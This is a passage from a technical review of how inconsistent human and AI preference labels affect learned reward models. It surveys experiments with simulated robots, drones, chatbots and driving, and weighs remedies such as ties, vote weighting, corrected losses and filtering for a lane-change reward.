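Metcalf and colleagues collected labels from 2,033 people while training a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk or run. They paused ten times during the first 190,000 steps of training to collect the labels. Each time, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs, and the researchers trained the reward model on the majority answers for 100 of the usable pairs. For comparison, they trained other policies on labels from a perfect simulated rater that used a hand-written reward.

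They scored all the policies with that same hand-written reward. A score of 1 means a policy did as well as one trained directly on that reward.

| Task | Human labels, up to step 190,000 | Synthetic labels, up to step 190,000 | Human labels, later steps | Synthetic labels, later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

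Policies trained on human labels performed as well as those trained on synthetic labels until the last round of labelling, when they fell behind. Over the same rounds, Fleiss' kappa had risen from about 0.1 to 0.45. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people have trouble guiding a policy once its behaviour is close to the target, but this doesn't fit all of their results. In the last two rounds, human labels matched the synthetic ones less often for walking but slightly more often for standing and running, and standing has by far the largest gap in performance.

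Two other explanations seem at least as likely. After the last round, the policies trained for another 310,000 steps on a reward that no longer changed. This gave them time to drift into behavior unlike the clips people had judged, where Tien and colleagues found the largest errors. The scoring may also be unfair to the human labels. The same hand-written reward produced the synthetic labels and scored the results, so a policy trained on human labels loses points whenever raters want something different from that reward, even if they all agree. When people labelled clips for walking, for example, the figure learned what is technically a running gait, with both feet off the ground at once.

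A low kappa also makes this training data look much noisier than it was, because kappa measures how often individual raters agree, while the reward model learned from majority votes. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair of clips, a kappa of 0.1 means that about 66% of them prefer the more popular clip. A majority vote of 50 such raters picks that clip about 99% of the time.

In the first round, all the policies started from the same clips, so the human and synthetic labels can be compared directly. The crowd's majority label matched the synthetic one on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Yet after a short period of training, the policies with human labels scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 on the three tasks, while those with synthetic labels scored 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to ties, which the crowd sometimes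 gave and the synthetic rater never did. The *B-Pref* results with the undecided rater support this explanation and also show that a mismatch with a reference label doesn't always harm the policy.

### Training only on pairs with high agreement

If disagreement means noise, training only on pairs where raters agree might work better. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the clips from the first round by training three reward models, one on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, one on the 100 with the lowest, and one on 100 random pairs. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest and lowest groups had 27 pairs in common.

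| Pairs used for training | Score for standing | Score for walking | Score for running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement produced the worst policy in every task. But the pairs with the highest agreement produced clearly worse policies than random pairs for standing and walking, and a slightly better one, by less than a standard deviation, for running.

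Majority labelling probably explains part of this. It records votes of 26 to 24 and 50 to 0 the same way, as a win, so the labels on the most divided pairs are close to random. Obvious pairs have reliable labels, but the reward model learns from them only that good behaviour beats terrible behaviour. It also needs comparisons between clips of similar quality to learn what separates them.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the whole dataset and sorted the labels by how strongly, on average, the models supported them. Then they trained a new model on each tenth of the sorted data. The two tenths with the least support produced models that did worse than guessing, and the next two produced models that were right about half the time. The rest were useful, but the tenth with the most support didn't produce the best model. That model's training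 loss fell quickly to zero, and the researchers think it learned superficial patterns.

The bottom group in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment consisted of pairs on which people were divided, whereas the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment consisted of labels that contradicted the rest of the dataset. Many of those labels were probably wrong. In a separate dataset, labels from the AI model GPT-4 matched only 16.4% of the 500 labels with the least support, compared with 95.6% of the 500 with the most. Removing wrong labels can therefore improve a dataset even when removing close pairs does not.

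The higher accuracy on agreed pairs in the Reasonable Crowd data doesn't show which pairs are best for training either, only that agreed pairs are easier to predict.

### Human labels for a real drone

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, one person gave 1,000 valid labels comparing clips of a simulated drone attempting continuous loops. The policy trained on these labels flew the loops in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone. Training and labelling took less than five hours.

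The same person had also written a reward formula for the task. Excluding 76 ties, the labels agreed with that formula on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%). If the formula were correct, 39% of the labels would be wrong, and a thousand of them would provide less information than 50 clean labels on close pairs. Since the policy worked, many of the apparent errors probably reflect things the rater valued but the formula left out, such as smoothness and timing.

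The experiment did not measure the rater's own consistency. The rater chose the first clip 519 times and the second 405 times, which is more uneven than chance would normally produce. The rater may have had a habit of favouring one side, or the order of the clips may not have been random. The rater also chose which version of the policy to fly, so the success doesn't depend on the labels alone.

Labels from several people can be harder to fit. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five methods of learning rewards for simulated robots. None predicted crowd-sourced human labels well, which the researchers attribute to differences in the raters' preferences.

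With simulated labels, the five methods differed in how well they predicted preferences, but their policies performed about equally well. Tien and colleagues found the reverse failure, in which good predictions led to bad policies. Training may explain the difference. Zhou and Biyik trained their policies only on recorded behaviour, which makes a policy less likely to reach situations where the reward is wrong.

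### What applies to a lane-change reward

None of these experiments involves cars, although researchers have collected crowd labels in the SMARTS driving simulator. A lane-change reward typically depends on a few thousand labels. The next table shows how many clean labels a dataset is equivalent to on close pairs, using the share (1 − 2e)² from the previous section, where e is the flip rate.

| Flip rate | 100,000 labels | 3,000 labels |
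|---|---|---|
| 15% | 49,000 | 1,470 |
| 30% | 16,000 | 480 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 120 |

The tolerance for 30% to 40% flipped labels is unlikely to apply to a small driving dataset. Chatbot datasets often have more labels than they need. Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset. Their reward models also started from language models pretrained on text, while a lane-change network may have to learn from the labels alone. A reward with only a few weights would need fewer labels than a large network.

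The loss of confidence carries over to driving clips because it follows from the form of the Bradley–Terry model, whatever is being compared. It can come with a weakened collision penalty, which test accuracy would not reveal.

The failures Tien and colleagues describe could also occur in driving, but their 3% figure isn't a threshold. Their clips included random flailing, and even the largest dataset came from only 324 recorded attempts. Clips from one competent driving policy would produce many more close pairs and a higher share of wrong labels. However, a policy that only chooses when to change lanes, while a separate system keeps its distance from the car ahead, has fewer ways to exploit a bad reward than a robot arm that can move freely. The risk grows if the policy also controls speed and steering, or drives on roads that the training clips don't cover.

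The evidence against keeping only the pairs that raters agree on most is suggestive but limited. It comes from three tasks with one simulated figure, after a single round of labelling, and from a language dataset sorted in a different way. For lane changes, discarding every pair on which raters disagree would remove most comparisons between two safe manoeuvres, so the reward model would learn little about driving style. The evidence for letting raters answer "tie" is somewhat stronger because it comes from both simulated and real raters.

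A team can run a similar test on its own task before paying for labels. It would treat a hand-written driving reward as the truth, generate 3,000 labels from it, flip a chosen fraction of them, fit the reward model, train the policy in simulation, and score the drives with the original reward. Repeating the test with flips concentrated in rain or on one side of the screen would show how much systematic errors matter for that simulator and network.

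## Ways to reduce or model inconsistent labels

The right remedy for inconsistent labels depends on what caused them. Better instructions can help raters who misunderstood the question, but not raters who can't see how fast the car is going. Voting cancels mistakes raters make independently, but not mistakes they share. Some remedies also create errors, for example by treating an uncommon preference as carelessness.

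### Instructions, examples and test questions

Teams can prevent some misreadings by telling raters what to judge. Worked examples show how to apply the criteria to real clips. Test questions with known answers identify raters who aren't watching the clips.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tried these measures with about 100 paid crowd workers who had no research experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. They gave the workers a task description, judging standards, and five comparisons already labelled and explained. They also mixed in a few comparisons with expert answers and discarded labels that fell below a required accuracy. When they noticed common mistakes, they improved the task description.

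These steps were tested on clips of a car turning left across traffic in the SMARTS simulator. Experts labelled 300 clips, and crowd workers labelled batches of 100. Workers who saw the examples agreed with the experts more often than workers who had only the description. Filtering raised agreement further, to 98%.

Part of this gain is automatic, because the filter removes labels that differ from expert answers and the final score measures agreement with expert answers. People who learn from expert examples can also pick up the experts' mistakes.

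Yuan and colleagues then trained driving policies on rewards fitted to crowd labels. For comparison, they also trained policies on a hand-designed reward with eight factors, and on a reward fitted to labels that a script generated from the hand-designed reward. The table shows the policies' success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Crowd labels | Scripted labels | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
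| Cruising | 62% | 55% | 71% |
| Left turn | 70% | 52% | 53% |
| Cut-in | 80% | 81% | 85% |
| Average | 71% | 63% | 70% |

Crowd labels had the highest average only because of the left turn. The hand-designed reward did better on the other two tasks, including the cut-in task, which is probably the closest to lane changing. The scripted labels always agreed with the hand-designed reward but led to the lowest average, so consistent labels don't guarantee a good policy. These results don't show how much the screening helped, because they compare sources of labels rather than filtered and unfiltered labels.

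Test questions are cheap, but a short test does not reliably separate good raters from mediocre ones. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, a rater who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing. A rater who answers correctly 90% of the time has a 96% chance, and one who answers correctly 75% of the time has a 41% chance.

A test that screens raters by their agreement with experts needs questions with obvious answers, such as whether a smooth lane change is better than a collision. If the test includes close calls or matters of taste, it will exclude careful raters who happen to disagree with the experts, and the remaining labels will look more consistent than people's preferences are.

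### Pairs that people can judge

A team can also avoid some near-ties by choosing the pairs carefully. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proposed a rule for this in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). For each possible pair, the algorithm calculates

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known.

The second term is high for pairs on which even a rater with a known reward function would hesitate. Subtracting it makes the algorithm less likely to choose pairs that people find hard to compare.

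Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally likely, and one puts more weight on speed than the other.

| Pair | Chance of choosing the first clip under each candidate | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two smooth lane changes, begun 45 and 50 metres behind a lorry | 50% and 50% | 0 bits |
| A fast drive into a short gap, or a slow drive into a long one | 95% and 5% | 0.71 bits |
| A smooth lane change, or a collision | 95% and 95% | 0 bits |

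The rule picks the second pair, where the rater will have a clear answer that the algorithm can't yet predict. Because it considers more than agreement, it should avoid the problem with training only on the highest-agreement pairs. The collision pair, for example, would produce very consistent labels but teach the model nothing.

The calculation is limited by the candidate rewards. If none of them includes comfort, the algorithm can't detect that a pair is hard to compare because one drive is faster and the other smoother. Early in training, random pairs may work as well, and Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which random selection was competitive in many tasks.

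### Teaching raters how to judge

Raters can also follow a different rule from the one the reward model assumes. The usual model adds up the rewards within a clip, called the partial return. People may instead judge by regret, or how far the car's decisions fell short of the best available ones. A car that cuts into a short gap without incident can have both a high partial return and high regret.

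Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose experiments on displayed scores and question wording are described earlier, also tried teaching people one of the two rules. They showed participants how to calculate the rule's quantity for a delivery vehicle's path, worked through an example, and gave them practice with feedback. Each participant then compared 50 pairs. The two trained groups and the untrained group had ten people each.

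Both trained groups followed their assigned rule more closely than the untrained group did (p < 0.01). Rewards learned from the regret group's labels led to near-optimal policies more often than rewards learned from untrained labels. The partial-return group's labels led to comparatively poor policies, even though they fitted the assumed model better. The researchers attribute this to the partial-return model, because labels that follow it may not contain enough information to identify the reward. Training raters to follow a model therefore helps only if labels that follow that model are suitable for learning the reward.

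Driving teams would want training to carry over to scenes raters haven't practised on. In another experiment, participants learned a rule with the delivery vehicle and then compared the paths of a spaceship in a new setting with different rewards. The partial-return training still significantly affected their answers, but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. Untrained people's answers were also already fairly close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement.

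One objection to training raters is that it steers their answers toward the team's own opinions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express preferences, not what people value. Their experiments can't show whether this holds for driving, because the researchers first taught every participant the same scoring rule and so never tested personal tastes. They also cite evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they think their answers will shape a learning system.

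The claim that training changes only how raters answer is convincing for an instruction such as "judge the decision, not the outcome", because raters with different tastes can all follow it. It is much weaker for "prefer the longer gap", which answers the question raters are supposed to judge for themselves. A team could test this by training a random half of its raters and comparing the two halves' votes on pairs where the choice is only a matter of taste, such as two safe drives at different speeds. If the votes differ, the training has changed more than how raters answer.

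### Ties and strength scales

A forced choice does not record how close the decision was. Raters can report this if the form offers a tie or a scale such as "slightly better" and "much better". A team should count "cannot tell" answers by scene before discarding them, because a cluster in rain, for example, means the reward model will have little evidence about driving in rain.

An ordinal model uses the full scale. It assumes that a rater perceives the reward gap with some random error and reports the band into which it falls. The chance that the answer lies below a threshold t is

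P(answer below t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − gap))).

For example, thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 separate five answers. If the first clip is better by 1, the model predicts that raters will choose "first much better" 26.9% of the time, "first slightly better" 35.4%, "tie" 19.5%, "second slightly better" 13.5% and "second much better" 4.7%.

If the thresholds are known, these five answers give 26% more information about the gap than a plain choice when the clips are equal, and six times as much when the gap is 4. Almost everyone chooses the same clip in a clear pair, so plain labels barely distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 5, but the proportion of raters answering "much" rather than "slightly" still differs between the two.

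In the same model, counting a tie as half a vote for each clip works well when raters answer "tie" only for small perceived gaps. If they do so when the perceived gap is under 0.5 in either direction, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.94 after fitting. If they do so whenever it is under 1.5, 55% of the answers are ties and the fitted gap falls to 0.62.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted ordinal models to chatbot comparisons on a seven-point scale. In earlier methods, developers chose numbers for each level by hand, such as a 95% chance of winning for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. The ordinal model learns the thresholds between levels together with the reward. The best version scored highest in 7 of 12 combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark. In one comparison with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, it reduced misranked pairs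 from 433 to 282.

They also report that shifting every training label by one level hardly affected the results. This is limited evidence of robustness because the test contains no reversed preferences. A one-level shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it can't make the other clip the winner. In a second test, they replaced labels at random, and performance held steady with 25% of the labels replaced. But if each replacement was equally likely to be any of the seven answers, only about 11% of the labels with a clear winner would have been reversed.

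Neither test covers raters who use the scale differently from one another. If one person's "much better" is another's "slightly better", shared thresholds will give the wrong strength of preference for both. Separate thresholds for each rater would help but require more labels per person. Raters also take longer to answer on a scale than to make a simple choice, and the evidence so far comes from text, not driving.

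### Repeated votes or more pairs

With a fixed budget, a team has to choose between several votes on each pair and a single vote on more pairs. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each rater independently gives it 75% of the time. A majority of three is then right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84%.

That clearly improves accuracy, but it uses three labels. To compare the options, we can define 1 unit as the information in one error-free label on a close pair. A label with flip rate e carries (1 − 2e)² units, so one label from these raters carries 0.25 units.

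| Labels | Accuracy of the majority | Information if all are on one pair, majority only | Information if each is on a different close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 95% | 0.81 | 2.25 |

Three labels on different pairs are worth 0.75 units, while a majority vote of three labels on the same pair is worth 0.47. Repeated votes on one pair can never be worth more than 1 unit here, because they all concern the same answer. For training, it is usually better to label more pairs, provided that the reward model can pool evidence across clips. A large network that memorises single labels loses some of this advantage.

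If a team already has several votes per pair, keeping the vote counts is better than reducing them to a majority. Distinguishing 3–0 from 2–1 votes raises the value of three votes from 0.47 to 0.52 units. Under the assumptions above, the majority is right 96% of the time after a 3–0 vote and 75% after a 2–1 vote, so the loss can use 0.96 and 0.75 as soft targets.

Raw vote shares are a better target when a split reflects real hesitation or differences in taste. Treating a 10–4 split as a 71% target is equivalent to training on all 14 labels separately, except for how much weight the pair gets. But a vote share from three raters is a very rough estimate, and an average of two opposing tastes may not suit anyone.

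Repeated votes are still needed to measure agreement between raters. They are also worth paying for to help identify raters who often contradict everyone else and to make test scores easier to interpret. If errors are independent, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 70% against single labels from these raters but 86% against the majority vote of nine raters. The team can correct the single-label score only if it knows the error rate, which it would normally learn from repeated labels.

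### Raters with different reliability

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each rater's reliability without knowing the right answers. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority votes, and counts how often each rater matches them. It then recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

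When there are two possible answers and a rater is equally likely to err on either, the rater's vote gets a weight of log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the rater's accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the 90% rater chooses clip A and two 60% raters choose clip B, the majority vote is B, but the weighted vote gives A an 80% probability of being correct.

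This method treats every pair as equally difficult, so a rater who happened to receive many near-ties looks careless. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues presented in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013), avoids the problem by combining rater reliability with the Bradley–Terry model. If p is the Bradley–Terry chance of preferring A, and h is the rater's reliability, then

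P(rater chooses A) = h × p + (1 − h)(1 − p).

A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary model, and 0.5 means the rater picks at random. Below 0.5, the rater tends to choose the opposite of what the shared reward predicts, so the fit counts their labels in reverse. This is useful when a rater has misunderstood which button to press.

Crowd-BT's reliability estimates are harmful when raters have different tastes. If 60% of raters always prefer the longer gap and 40% always prefer the shorter one, the model can fit every label perfectly by giving the majority a reliability of 1 and the minority a reliability of 0, which turns the minority's labels into extra votes for the majority. Restricting reliability to at least 0.5 would stop this reversal, but the model would still ignore the minority. Labels on obvious pairs provide a check, since a rater who rejects clips with collisions but prefers short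 gaps isn't careless.

The method also needs enough labels from each person. If a rater is 75% accurate, an estimate of that accuracy from 100 comparisons with known answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With ten comparisons, the standard error is 14 points, which is too large to distinguish a mediocre rater from a good one.

### Separate rewards for different tastes

When raters disagree because they want different things, a team can fit one reward model per group, as in the lane-change study. This removes an error that no voting method can fix, but leaves less data for each model. If 3,000 labels are split evenly between two groups, random errors in each group's fitted reward are about 1.4 times as large as they would be with all the labels. Splitting is worthwhile if the groups differ by more than that extra error.

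The most extreme option is to train a separate model for each rater. Muslimani and colleagues did this for two simulated robots, using individual ratings from six people for one and seven for the other. They turned each person's 113 to 159 ratings into thousands of pairs by ranking the rated clips. Getting one person's data this way takes little rating effort, but the pairs contain no more evidence than the original ratings. Because they come from a ranking, the pairs also can't form a cycle, even if the person's direct comparisons would have.

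With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the resulting policies for a hopping robot earned 991 points on average, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the task's true reward. This much data is enough to train individual models, but they may be too inaccurate to use for driving.

Asking raters about each attribute separately can let a team pool more of their labels. Two raters who disagree about whether going faster justifies leaving less room may still agree about which drive was faster and which left more room. Yuan and colleagues tested this approach with a simulated walking figure and five attributes, including speed and stride length. They could make one trained policy change its speed and posture while it was walking by changing the target levels of the attributes. In a car, the passenger could choose the balance between speed and room. However, raters have to give several answers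 per pair, and the team has to know in advance which attributes matter.

### Corrected and smoothed losses

Random label flips shrink the fitted reward gaps. If the flip rate e is known, a team can undo this by including e in the model. The corrected loss replaces the Bradley–Terry probability p with e + (1 − 2e)p, the probability after flips.

Label smoothing looks similar, but its purpose is to stop a network from pushing the gap towards infinity to fit a single label. It replaces a target of 100% for the chosen clip with, say, 90%, and gives the other clip 10%. The best gap for a pair with one label is then log(0.90/0.10) = 2.2. On average, 10% smoothing has the same effect on the fitted gap as flipping another 10% of the labels, so it increases the compression.

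The next table shows what each loss does to a pair with a true gap of 2 if 15% of labels are flipped.

| Loss | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.19 |
| Corrected for 5% flips | 1.36 |
| Corrected for 15% flips | 2.00 |
| Corrected for 20% flips | 2.83 |
| Ordinary, with 10% smoothing | 0.91 |

Overestimating the flip rate by five percentage points exaggerates the gap by 41%. A single rate for the whole dataset also can't correct for flips that depend on the weather or on which side of the screen a clip is on. Pan and colleagues added flipped labels to three chatbot datasets and found that one standard correction helped only slightly. On one dataset, it reduced the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.080.

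Another option is to change the labels. For chatbot comparisons, Wang and colleagues reversed the labels that their ten reward models supported least, and models trained on those labels became more accurate. Softer targets also helped on the labels with the most support.

Reversing labels is riskier than smoothing them. The ten models learned from the same dataset, so their predictions tend to match the majority view in it. A correct label for an unusual scene, or a label from a rater with uncommon taste, could look like a mistake and be reversed. Rewatching a sample of the suspect clips would reveal such errors before they affect the reward.

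### Limiting the influence of suspect labels

Some recent methods reduce the effect of suspect labels during training. Muslimani and colleagues propose a loss called Soft-TAC, after the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of clips matches a person's. Without ties, and with the reward gap measured in favour of the clip that the rater chose, the loss for one label is

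1 − tanh(α × gap),

where α controls how sharply the loss reacts to the gap. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so one label can never cost more than 2. If the reward model already puts the chosen clip 3 points behind and α is 1, the slope of the loss is only 0.01, compared with 0.95 for cross-entropy. The algorithm largely gives up on that label instead of letting it pull against the others.

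In Gran Turismo 7, the researchers first learned a reward for fast driving. The cars completed laps in 271 seconds on average with Soft-TAC and 278 seconds with cross-entropy. Out of 552 cars, the average number that failed to finish a lap fell from 11 to about 1. But the 1,429 pairs were labelled by a program that compared lap times, not by people.

Human experts ranked the pairs for aggressive and timid driving by watching video. Compared with the cross-entropy rewards described in the first section, Soft-TAC gave overtaking about twice the weight in the aggressive style (2.7) and tripled the collision penalty in the timid style (2.4). The resulting policies differed from the cross-entropy policies in the expected direction on several measures. However, the only statistically significant difference, out of eight across both styles, was that the aggressive Soft-TAC policy drove off the track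 more often. Soft-TAC's advantage was also not significant in three other simulated tasks with human labels.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that noisy labels lead Soft-TAC to the same best reward as clean ones if the flip rate is below 50% on every pair, some available reward fits all the clean labels, and α grows without limit. The flip rate can vary between pairs. The experiments used α = 1, so they did not meet the third condition. The first condition fails if a camera angle misleads most raters on a pair, and the second fails if preferences are circular.

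Soft-TAC also removes the link between how the labels for a pair split and the size of the learned reward gap. If 55% of the labels favour clip A, cross-entropy is lowest at a reward gap of 0.20, but the average Soft-TAC loss keeps falling as the gap grows, just as it would for a 95% majority. This matters for driving because a policy trained on the reward may take too much or too little risk for a small gain. In practice, other pairs and limits on the weights keep the gaps finite, but they don't restore the missing information.

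Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, leaves out suspect examples. It matches labels with the reward model's predictions using optimal transport, a technique for pairing two sets of items with the least total mismatch. The mismatch is greater if the two examples have different content or if the label differs from the prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share of the data, so it can ignore labels that conflict with the predictions for similar examples.

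After the researchers added flipped labels to three chatbot datasets, SelectiveRM had the lowest squared error of the methods they compared. Its error was 0.063 on the dataset where the standard correction's was 0.080. Language models trained with its reward also scored higher on three safety tests than models trained with an ordinary reward.

The method relies on clean labels being more consistent with similar examples than wrong ones are, which may not hold for rare dangers. If two lane changes look almost the same but one has a motorcycle hidden behind a van, the correct label for the dangerous clip may look like an error. The mathematical guarantee covers only the examples that the method keeps, so it does not cover correct labels discarded this way.

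The team must also decide how much data to keep. The best share was roughly 1 minus the noise rate, which the researchers controlled by adding the noise themselves. A driving team would have to estimate that rate, and automatic estimates easily mistake disagreement over nearly equal clips for labeling errors. SelectiveRM also takes more computing power than an ordinary fit, and it currently scores single responses, so a team would have to adapt it to comparisons.

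### AI raters

An AI model can label clips much more cheaply than crowd workers, but it needs the same tests as a human rater. A team should show it each pair twice with the sides switched, include test questions with obvious answers, and compare its answers with those of several people on clips that were not used to write its instructions.

A match rate alone doesn't show how useful the labels are. GPT-5 matched 82% of one expert's labels on the progress-only pairs in *DriveCritic*. If the other 18% were random errors on close pairs, each label would be worth about 0.41 units, more than a label from a human who is right 75% of the time. If the errors were systematic, for example because the model always favoured the faster car when a pedestrian was partly hidden, more labels would only reinforce them.

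Asking the same AI model to label a pair several times doesn't create independent votes. If the model is wrong about the same 18% of pairs in every run, a majority vote over nine runs is also wrong 18% of the time, even though within-rater consistency is perfect. Programs that flag inconsistent labels would miss these errors too. A team can save money by letting the model label most pairs and paying several people to judge a random sample from each type of scene, with extra pairs from rare and dangerous scenes.
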